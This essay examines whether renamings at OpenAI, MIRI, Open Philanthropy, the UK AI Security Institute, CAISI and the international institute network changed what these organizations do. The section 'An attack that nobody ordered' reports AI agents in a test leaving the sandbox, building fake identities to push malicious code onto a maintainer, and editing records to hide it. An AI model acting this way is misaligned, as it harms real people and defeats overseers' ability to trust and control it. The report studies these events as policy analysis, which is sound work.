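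A company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere, so these closures are weaker evidence than a count of people or computing power would be. By contrast, Kolter testified in court that the Safety and Security Committee had formally asked OpenAI to postpone two model releases and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. OpenAI also paused some training and testing in 2026 as a new model, Astra, approached the company's highest level of cyber risk. Delays cost money, so safety is one of OpenAI's operative goals, but it is unclear how often it takes priority over the others.

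### "Iterative deployment"

David Robinson, who oversaw the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches of leading models, thinks safety doesn't take priority often enough. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarizes the essay he published in October after resigning. Robinson had worked at the company for three and a half years and helped draft its Preparedness Framework.

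Robinson objects mainly to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. The idea comes from software, where a programmer can usually fix a mistake the next morning. Robinson wants safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, whose engineers try to prevent the first accident. Wallstreetcn quotes Robinson as saying that, as far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone at OpenAI who had practical experience keeping planes in the air or reactors from melting down.

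OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Kolter's testimony supports the claim about holding models back but doesn't address Robinson's complaint about expertise.

The phrase "iterative deployment" is more likely than "safely" to influence OpenAI's work, because it describes what to do when something goes wrong. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls it one of the most important things the company has figured out and traces it to 2019, when OpenAI held back the language model GPT-2 over a worry it later decided was misplaced. By this account, the experience came before the phrase. The phrase may still have helped OpenAI apply a lesson from GPT-2 to systems that can break into other companies, though nobody has published internal records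 that would show this.

Altman's 2026 principles repeat OpenAI's mission word for word but leave out a promise from its 2018 charter. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The principles say only that OpenAI may need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the company hasn't formally withdrawn the promise.

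### Testing the OpenAI case

The dates give little support to the claim that dropping "safely" from its mission changed OpenAI's goals. Before it filed the new wording, OpenAI had already taken investors' money, under-resourced and then closed the Superalignment team, and lost its AGI Readiness team. The 2026 closures came after the filing, but they continued a pattern that was already two years old.

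It is only partly known who chose the wording and why. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", but this doesn't explain why OpenAI changed the wording on its tax form when it did. The most likely reason is the agreement with California, which set the mission as the one in the nonprofit's legal founding document and required the company to adopt an identical mission. That gave lawyers good reason to make every official text match.

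OpenAI's safety work did change, but not all in one direction. It closed safety teams but also gave a committee the power to stop launches. Anthropic's mission, to ensure that the world "safely" makes the transition through transformative AI, kept the word that OpenAI dropped. In February 2026, Anthropic still withdrew its commitment to pause, so keeping "safely" evidently doesn't stop a company from abandoning a promise that would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

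The rewording mostly followed changes that investors, competitors and internal politics had already brought about. Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when the board briefly fired Altman, and Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, lost influence because he had voted for the firing. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of computing power from the start. In neither account did the mission statement contribute to the shortage.

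### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has changed its aims more radically than OpenAI has. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The novelist Vernor Vinge had popularized the mathematical term "singularity" as a name for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, which Yudkowsky wanted to hasten.

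| Period | Name | Main aim or work |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Hasten the arrival of advanced AI |
| By about 2005 | The same | Prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe |
| 2013 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | The same aim, mainly through mathematical research |
| 2024 | The same | The same aim, mainly through public communication and policy |

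Yudkowsky described the first change in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. Around 2000 he began to study how to give a machine good goals, mostly as insurance in case he was wrong. He later thought his reasons for starting hadn't mattered much, because working on the problem every day made his original plan look more and more dangerous.

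Yudkowsky was writing about "Friendly AI" by 2001, before he had fully changed his mind. By his own account, the work changed his aims, and he coined the phrase to describe work he had already begun, though one could argue that naming the problem made it possible to work on. He was also looking back years later, and people tend to make their changes of mind sound tidier than they were.

MIRI kept "Singularity" in its name for years after its founder had stopped wanting to hasten the singularity. It gave up the name for practical reasons. People could easily confuse it with Singularity University, a separate company that ran courses for executives. In December 2012, that company bought MIRI's annual conference and the rights to the old name, and MIRI took its present name the next month.

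The word "Research" in MIRI's new name matched its work. After selling its conference, MIRI cut back on outreach and began running mathematics workshops. The same few managers decided on the sale, the name and the research plan together, so it is hard to say that any one of them caused the others.

MIRI later made research a lower priority, despite having the word in its name. In 2018 it said it would keep most new results private by default. In 2020 it reported that the research program it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that its priorities were now policy and communications, with research third, and several of its theorists left later that year. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, then wrote a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that calls for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

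MIRI also changed its plans before its wording, though it changed its means rather than its goal. Its leaders lost confidence that technical work would succeed in time, and then began to write for people who had never heard of "decision theory" or "corrigibility". The Alignment Research Center, which also has "research" in its name and worries about similar dangers, kept working on theory. The two groups differed in how promising they thought their research was, which explains the split much better than their names do.

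MIRI is a useful case because it had at most a few dozen staff, a founder who writes down nearly everything he thinks, and little commercial pressure. Those are also reasons to be careful about generalizing from it. Vocabulary alone is unlikely to change an organization's goals when one person's opinion can redirect the whole organization. It may matter more in a company with thousands of employees, many of whom know the mission only from its wording.

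### From effective altruism to AI safety

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. For most of its history, it advised mainly that couple.

The organization took its new name from mathematics, where a coefficient multiplies the term next to it. Its staff wanted to suggest that they could multiply the effect of other donors' money. They were also tired of people confusing them with other organizations that had "Open" in their names, including OpenAI.

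Open Philanthropy's work had changed before its name did, so the new name described what it was already doing. In 2024 it set up a fund of more than $100 million with several other donors to reduce lead poisoning, and in March 2025 it announced another, of $120 million, to promote economic growth and scientific progress. The new name could still have an effect, for instance if wealthy donors find it easier to give through an organization that doesn't sound like someone else's foundation.

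The funder also renamed its AI grant program from "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" to "navigating transformative AI". In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research, on subjects such as detecting deceptive models, though someone who read only the new name, which omits "risk", might expect grants for retraining workers or for AI in medicine. Comparing the program's grants from year to year is a better way to tell whether it is drifting than relying on its name.

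The groups it funds have changed more slowly. Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, whose student groups used to introduce them to global poverty and animal welfare before AI. Since about 2022, more groups have recruited under the name "AI safety" alone.

One explanation for the rewording is that organizations wanted to avoid being associated with effective altruism after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in scandal in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most prominent donors.

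The dates suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In February 2022, nine months before the collapse, the researcher Neel Nanda urged effective altruists to simplify their pitch, because people can worry about a disaster that might kill them without accepting a theory of charity. Students at Harvard and MIT started separate AI safety groups the same year. In 2023 Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for building the effective altruist community, argued that recruiters should talk more about existential risk and less about effective altruism and longtermism. Zabel thought "effective altruist" had become an awkward label for people whose real common interest was preventing catastrophe.

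So recruiters had already narrowed their goal, and the scandal probably sped up the change in wording. Still, this is one of the more plausible cases in which new wording could later change a group's goals. A student who joins an "AI safety" group hasn't agreed to compare AI with malaria, and may never ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The group can also now attract engineers who find effective altruism off-putting. After several years of such recruits, the membership could have different priorities, even if the founders only meant to change how they advertised the group. Surveys of why new members joined, before and after a group changed its name, would help show whether this happens.

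### Counting people trained

Groups that recruit and train people for a field call their work "field-building". They describe newcomers as entering a "funnel" or a "pipeline", terms from sales and hiring. A sales funnel comes with a measure, the share of people who move from each stage to the next, and an assumption that having more people at the top is good.

Suppose a funder has $1 million and can pay for either an online course or a residency where experienced researchers supervise newcomers.

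| | Online course | Residency |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $500 | $25,000 |
| People trained | 2,000 | 40 |
| People who then work in AI safety | 20 (1 percent) | 24 (60 percent) |
| People who would not have done so otherwise | 15 | 12 |

The course looks 50 times better than the residency if the funder counts people trained. The residency looks slightly better if the funder counts people who get jobs in the field. But selective programs tend to choose applicants who would have succeeded anyway, and if that is true of half the residents, the course looks better again. None of these figures measures whether the new researchers reduced the danger, which was the purpose of training them.

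The results in the first row are easy to collect, but those in the last row require guessing what people would have done if they hadn't taken the course. A director who has to report to a funder every six months will be tempted to rely on the first row. If the director then shortens the course so that more people finish it, that is goal displacement of the kind Kerr found among the insurance clerks.

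Training programs know the limits of counting graduates, and the better ones track what their graduates do afterward. In a 2024 survey by the mentoring program MATS, almost four in five of the alumni who answered said they were working on AI alignment. This figure is much more informative than the number of graduates, but it depends on who answered and what they count as alignment work. A graduate who joins a leading AI company's safety team may also help that company compete.

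The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours counted the people who had significantly changed their career plans because of its advice. In 2015 it attended Y Combinator, a training program for startups. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the program, defines a startup as a company designed to grow fast and considers 5 to 7 percent a week a good growth rate. 80,000 Hours later scored each change of plan by its expected impact and set targets for the total.

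80,000 Hours had been counting changed plans for years before it joined Y Combinator, so the startup vocabulary didn't introduce the measure. The emphasis on growth may have made the total seem more important. Staff later noticed that the score gave too little weight to a small number of very valuable careers. They replaced it with one that gave those careers far more weight, a kind of correction that organizations with a bad target often fail to make.

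### Nonprofits that talk like businesses

Sociologists began studying how business practices and vocabulary spread among charities long before AI safety had field-builders. In *The Rationalization of Charity* (2009), Hokyu Hwang and Walter Powell used interviews with the leaders of 200 Bay Area charities to look for four practices: strategic planning, independent financial audits, numerical evaluation of programs and the use of consultants. The same charities later provided the evidence on strategic plans.

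Charities with paid staff and full-time managers had adopted more of these practices. Leaders trained in management promoted them, while doctors, lawyers and other traditional professionals were no keener on them than leaders without credentials. This supports the idea that people bring vocabulary with them from their training. A charity that hires someone with a management degree is likely to get the words "metrics" and "deliverables" along with someone who knows how to produce them, so it would be a mistake to attribute the new manager's work to the vocabulary.

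The study looked at a single point in time, so it can't show which came first. A charity might have hired a professional manager because its board had already decided to run it more like a company. A funder could also be behind both the manager and the evaluation, since a foundation that pays for one may ask for the other.

Florentine Maier, Michael Meyer and Martin Steinbereithner (2016) reviewed 599 publications on nonprofits that had become more like businesses. They distinguished nonprofits that adopt business goals, such as earning income, from those that adopt business methods and those that adopt business rhetoric. A nonprofit can adopt one of these without the others. A food bank can use a company's inventory software without wanting to make money, and its director can talk about "customers" while the volunteers work the same way they did before.

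Some researchers found that business methods helped nonprofits win money and respect, while others found little benefit or warned that the organizations were drifting from their missions. These findings may differ because "business-like" covers several different changes. In 2004, Raymond Dart found that even within a single Canadian social service charity, the term could refer to a program's goals, how staff delivered a service, management, or just the way people talked.

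For AI safety groups, these studies suggest watching who joins and what funders ask for. A training program that starts to talk about "scaling" but keeps the same staff and reports the same kinds of results to its donors has probably not changed its goals. Its goals probably will change if it hires a growth manager whose bonus depends on enrollment, even if its website still describes a mission of preventing catastrophe.

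## Government institutes: from safety to security, standards and measurement

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and a year later ten governments formed an international network of such institutes. By the end of 2025, both institutes and the network had dropped "safety" from their names. The dates of these changes are known and the institutes publish much of what they do, so outsiders can compare their work before and after.

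### Harm from any source, and harm from an attacker

Safety means preventing harm, whatever causes it. Security means defending against an adversary, who looks for weaknesses and adapts when defenders fix them.

An adversary changes what testers have to look for. Suppose one question in 100,000 gets a dangerous answer out of a model. If ordinary users send the model a million questions, about ten will get such an answer, and a tester who worries about accidents can ask whether ten is acceptable. An attacker who finds one of those questions can get the dangerous answer every time and post the question online. A tester who worries about attacks therefore has to look for the worst case, and the average rate is of little use.

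Safety and security also have different publishing habits. Air accident investigators publish what went wrong so that other airlines can avoid it, but publishing an unrepaired weakness in a computer system helps attackers.

| What happens | Is it a safety problem? | Is it a security problem? |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model to plan an attack | Yes | Yes |
| A spy steals a model's weights and never uses them | Hardly | Yes |
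| A hiring system turns down good applicants from one ethnic group | Yes | No |
| An AI agent attacks a stranger's software to finish its task | Yes | Yes, if the model counts as the adversary |

The last row matters most for these institutes. AI control researchers treat the model as a possible adversary and design monitoring and limits meant to work even if the model tries to get around them. "Security" can therefore cover much of alignment research, but it is much harder to stretch to biased hiring. If the word determined the work, a security institute would drop research on bias but could keep research on alignment.

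### The British announcement

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the acronym AISI. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would also gain a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

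In the same press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

This is hard to reconcile with what the government said in 2023. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quotes the original aim of exploring all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The stated goal had since narrowed, whether or not the staff's work had changed.

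In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee on science, Kyle (2025) explained that his department would deal with bias outside the institute, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its own work on AI assurance. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He ended by warning that risks might come not only from people misusing models but also from "the models themselves", which a strict definition of security would exclude.

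The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society, was "deeply concerned". Khlaaf (2025), of the AI Now Institute, was more worried about the security work itself. She pointed to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could give military systems approval before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry, but the government had announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name.

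The politics of that week suggest another reason for the change. Days earlier, the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as Axios reported. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", though he added that Britain couldn't have the benefits without mitigating the risks. A British institute that relies on American companies for early access to their models had good reason to avoid a word that Washington disliked. The date of the government's decision isn't public, so it may have planned the change before Vance spoke.

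### What AISI did before and after

AISI lists its reports, grants and partnerships on its blog, which makes Kyle's promise fairly easy to check.

| Subject | As the Safety Institute | As the Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Tests of cyber, chemical and biological abilities (May 2024) | Frequent tests of cyber abilities; work on AI models used in biology (October 2026) |
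| Loss of human control | Plans for safety cases on this risk (August 2024) | Studies of how to control AI agents (from April 2025); tests for misalignment (from November 2025) |
| Crime | Nothing under that heading | Future AI-enabled crime (2025); child abuse images (December 2025); fraud (2026) |
| Effects on society | Whether people want humanlike AI (September 2024) | Chatbots and voters (September 2025); persuasion (December 2025); productivity at work (February 2026) |
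| Bias | Nothing under that heading | Nothing under that heading |

None of the 25 posts from before the renaming mentions bias in its title or summary. A general post about testing methods could still have covered it, so someone at the institute may have worked on the subject. But bias was evidently more prominent in the government's description of the institute than in what the institute publicized. Kyle's promise was mostly true of the institute's operative goals, but not of its stated ones.

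More surprisingly, the row on society shows that AISI published more work on this subject under its new name than under the old one. Studies of whether chatbots mislead voters, or whether AI makes office workers more productive, have no obvious place in an institute devoted to weapons and crime, so its staff evidently still pursued other interests after the name changed.

Grants follow a similar pattern. The institute invited applications for "systemic AI safety" grants of up to £200,000 in October 2024 and announced 20 winners in April 2025 under the same program name. The first fund it created as the Security Institute offered grants of the same size. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the money was for protecting critical industries and preventing misuse, and also for keeping highly capable systems under human oversight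 and control. In February 2026 the institute and its partners announced the first 60 projects in a £27 million program on alignment. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described the institute's methods for testing whether models reliably follow the goals their developers intended.

One change in AISI's blog does look like an effect of the word "security". AISI filed three posts under "Safety Cases", the last four days before the renaming, and none since. It filed its first post under "Control" eight weeks after the renaming and three more by the end of 2025. So work on loss of control moved from an idea borrowed from safety engineering to one that treats the model as an opponent.

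This is weak evidence at most, because a paper that appeared in April was probably under way before February, and researchers outside government had been developing control methods since 2023. The institute also published an example safety case in May 2025 under a different heading.

The changes that Kyle explicitly ordered are easier to trace. AISI now has a team on criminal misuse and publishes work on the crimes he named. In 2026 it also compared open models, including China's DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the leading closed ones, and found them four to seven months behind in hacking ability. But Kyle could have ordered both kinds of work without changing the name, and AISI would have had to look at open models anyway as they improved.

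A blog also shows only what an institute wants to publicize. Two posts could represent the work of two people or forty. Figures for staff and computing power by subject would be a much better guide to whether alignment has kept its share of the institute's work.

### An attack that nobody ordered

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents had been trying to break into simulated computer networks. The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went outside the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

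In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

No terrorist or criminal was involved. The agent was trying to solve the exercise, and nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led it to conclude that no legitimate solution existed, but it behaved the same way in others where it had everything it needed. This case didn't quite fit the purpose Kyle gave the institute in Munich, which was about people who would use AI against Britain, but it was exactly the kind of problem covered by the last paragraph of his letter.

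AISI designed the test to find out what a capable human criminal could do with each model, so it gave the models internet access and asked the developers to turn off their filters. If the model is seen as the criminal's tool, there is little reason to tell it whom to leave alone. Nobody gave the agents that instruction or set up real-time monitoring of the runs.

The new name probably didn't cause this. AISI points out that such settings were common in the field, and that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and failed to revisit the decision soon enough. Anthropic's own tests had gone wrong in a similar way without any change of name. People were also in the habit of asking what a bad person could do with a model before the Security Institute existed.

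AISI's response is good evidence that its goals go beyond security in the narrow sense. It is restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, and an institute that cared only about security could have stopped there, but AISI also said it would study the incident as a failure of alignment. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 behaved as it did and what the case showed about overseeing such models.

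The episode also partly addresses Khlaaf's worry about independence, because AISI described in detail how a product of Anthropic, its partner since the day of the renaming, had tried to deceive a member of the public. But AISI still depends on such companies for permission to test a model with the filters off.

### A new name as protection

Some people close to these institutes thought a change of name might help the work survive. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 until January 17, 2025, just before President Trump took office. In a talk that March, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) said the British name change looked to him like a difference in branding "without anything deeper down below". He thought the American institute benefited from testing mainly for national security risks, because a new administration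 would want to know, as the old one had, whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

Reich believed that this had happened before. In his account, people who worried about human extinction in the mid-2010s talked about "x-risk" (existential risk), a term that meant little to officials. They began to say "catastrophic risk" instead, and someone built a demonstration of how AI could help with a biological weapon. "And it worked," Reich said, although he couldn't name anyone who had planned it. He described the change without endorsing it.

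He also noticed a drawback, which he called path dependence. Suppose researchers who are mainly worried about losing control of AI win a budget by promising to test for biological weapons. They then have to hire biologists and report on biology each year, and the minister who approved the money will ask about it. After a few years, the tests they offered as a way into government have become their job. A member of Reich's audience raised a related concern that a focus on national security might be worse for things like users' privacy.

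The British record fits Reich's view fairly well. The institute took a name that suited the politics of 2025, then spent more on alignment than that name suggests. But this doesn't show that the new name protected the research. The Labour government might have funded the same work under the old name, and Canada and Singapore have kept institutes with "safety" in their names. Minutes of the discussions between Kyle's office and the institute would help, particularly if they showed who asked for the sentence about risks from the models themselves.

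### The American center

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), keeping it within NIST. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, compare the institute's purposes before and after the change. The founders started from two premises, that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that safety depends on science. They wanted standard measures for advanced AI, cooperation with other countries on reducing risks, and a better science of testing.

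Lutnick introduced the new center by complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Carvão and colleagues conclude that the government had shifted its focus from reducing long-term risk to speed and competition. They accept that security is easier to measure than safety, but think it may be too narrow.

Lutnick's announcement dropped "safety" as a purpose but kept many of the tests that had served it, so it was less of a break than this quotation implies. He asked the center to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to test their models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. The old institute had tested for much the same dangers. The center's new duties were to assess foreign rivals' AI systems and to resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

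The search for another name began while Joe Biden was still president. Axios reported in February 2025 that a bipartisan bill to establish a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" had passed a committee of Congress in 2024. Some supporters of government testing evidently already thought that the word "safety" made the institute harder to defend.

Congress had never authorized or funded the institute, so according to Reich it ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. He recalled about 20 to 25 people at a staff retreat in 2024. Stanford paid Reich, so he cost the government nothing. The director left around the change of president, but in March 2025 most of the staff were still there, as far as Reich knew, and no company had withdrawn from the voluntary testing. He feared that general cuts to the federal workforce would destroy the institute by accident.

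Testing continued. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on someone's behalf. The center also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that month. In early 2026 it launched an initiative on AI agents, whose stated purposes include wider adoption and American dominance.

The US institute's work with its British counterpart allows a rough comparison from before and after the renaming. In November and December 2024, the two safety institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both American models, before release. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. That result is equally useful for assessing a danger and for tracking who is ahead. Three joint reports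 are too few to show a trend, and CAISI may test American models without publishing the results.

Some of the most sensitive testing may happen outside CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department. President Trump's June 2, 2026 order on advanced AI presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order requires the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, according to the law firm Armstrong Teasdale's summary, *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). If a company's ability to release a model comes to depend on these tests, CAISI could lose much of its importance even if it keeps its name and published duties.

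The same order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The administration was asking for earlier access to models a year after it had removed "safety" from the institute's name. Models had become much better at breaking into computers during that year, which seems a sufficient reason for the request.

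Politics explains most of the American case. A new administration with different priorities added duties that reflected them, and its commerce secretary chose a name to match. The institute's survival probably mattered too, though mainly to its staff and their supporters in Congress. The word itself explains very little, as the comparison with Britain suggests. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other, but they diverged because their governments wanted different things from them. The British institute now runs a £27 million program on alignment, while the American one is best known for cybersecurity, standards and assessments of Chinese models.

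### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. A simpler reason is that the British and American institutes no longer had "safety" in their names. Every government could accept the word "measurement", including that of the United States, whose vice president disliked talk of safety.

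This new vocabulary comes from laboratory science. It could change the network's goals in a way that "security" would not, because people can measure something carefully without saying why it matters, while a security specialist at least has to say who might attack.

The network discussed a related problem in San Diego, where members considered whether evaluations should use "risk models". AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* defines these as theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. For example, a test might show that a model answers 70 percent of difficult chemistry questions correctly. A risk model might add that beginners usually fail at one particular step in making a poison, and that the questions cover that step. Without the risk model, the score only measures chemistry ability, and a minister can't tell from it whether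 to worry. The network left the question open, partly because some evaluations are meant to measure performance rather than risk.

A network of safety institutes might have found this question easier. It existed to prevent harm, so a test with no connection to harm would have been hard to justify. If members now spend years making such tests more precise, they will have good procedures that serve no clear purpose.

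So far there is little sign of this. The network's members first agreed that evaluators must decide what a test is for before they design it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, completed in July 2026 for outside organizations that test AI. It covers how to choose a test, compare results fairly and bring out a model's full ability. The network's next topic is agents.

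Three members also published papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it, starting with how to identify the relevant risks. The French institute, whose name contains "evaluation" and "security", advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. Canada's institute still has "safety" in its name, but it showed a security specialist's caution when it argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding material that would help someone make a weapon or get around a model's protections.

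A reader of these papers would struggle to guess which institutes had kept the word "safety". Comparing institutes that kept a word with those that dropped it is the best test of the word's influence, but the test is weaker here than it looks because the network had chosen the questions for all of them.

There is little earlier work to compare with the new guidance. In July 2025, before the network changed its name, members completed a joint exercise in testing AI agents. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, whereas the guidance doesn't deal with particular dangers. But the exercise was also meant to improve testing methods, so the network was interested in measurement well before it added the word to its name.

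### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". Of all these renamings, this one comes closest to changing only the name.

The president chose the term "super intelligence" for reasons that had little to do with any agency's work. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first.

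The executive order kept the legal meaning the same by defining Super Intelligence as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. That is a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals that people set, which includes spam filters. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

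Agencies moved at different speeds, and the order set no deadline for switching. Three days after the signing, the White House website still had the slogan "Lead the World in AI" (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). The State Department extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, 2026). At NASA, staff had to change digital systems as well as publications, and senior officials pressed them to hurry, which worried some employees (Dinner, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, 2026).

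By December most officials were complying, but both terms were still in use. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the Energy Department had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. Researchers had presumably planned and named those projects before anyone proposed the new term.

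NIST, CAISI's parent agency, updated its general page on AI the day after the order. The page dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. It lists research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices, which were also NIST's activities under the old term. Nothing suggests that anyone at NIST started or stopped a project because of the new term.

Two months is too short to rule out an effect, since agencies plan their budgets a year or more ahead. Still, the result so far is what one would expect from a word introduced without an associated measure, remedy or job. The main drawback has been the time employees spend replacing the word.

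New work began under the new name. The administration set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, led by the director of national intelligence, which has issued guidance on how companies should comply with the rules. But the president could have created such a task force under the old name.

The word "superintelligence" may affect public debate more than it affects the agencies. Researchers had used it for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, and had argued about why such a system might be dangerous. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. Under the government's definition, that ban would cover spam filters. An official who wants to warn colleagues about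 the hypothetical system now needs another word for it.

The term may have kept a few of its old associations. On December 4, Trump praised it as more accurate than "artificial" but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super", and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that." One remark is very weak evidence that the word makes anyone more cautious. Models had also been breaking into real companies' systems all summer, which would worry a president regardless of the term he used.

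A later part of the order could affect agencies' work more directly. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until November 28 to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Wiley expects any new definition to affect the laws that authorize NIST's work on AI standards and other agencies' research programs. A narrower definition could change the scope of those laws by removing some systems from the programs. Congress may not cooperate. Representative Ted Lieu of California has said that Congress will use "SI" only for models close to superintelligence in the older sense.

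California has told its agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Wiley warns that federal wording could diverge from that of state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programs. A company that sells the same system to the federal government and to California may soon have to use different terms for each, while its auditors will still be working from standards that use "AI".

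## Standards bodies: whose risk is being managed

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to do something. One sets the size of bank cards so that every card fits every machine. Others list the procedures and records an organization should have, so that an auditor can check for them.

"Risk" is a central word in AI standards. Their writers could borrow it from business management, where it means a threat to a company's plans, or from product safety engineering, where it means the chance that a product will hurt someone.

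### How a private document gains legal force

Most international AI standards come from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain, which send experts to a committee that tries to agree on a text before the members vote. Europe has two similar organizations, CEN and CENELEC. Companies can usually ignore a standard unless a customer insists on it.

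The EU gives some standards legal force. Since 1985 its product laws have typically set general requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes such standards, and the CE mark on products that comply, as long-established tools for product safety.

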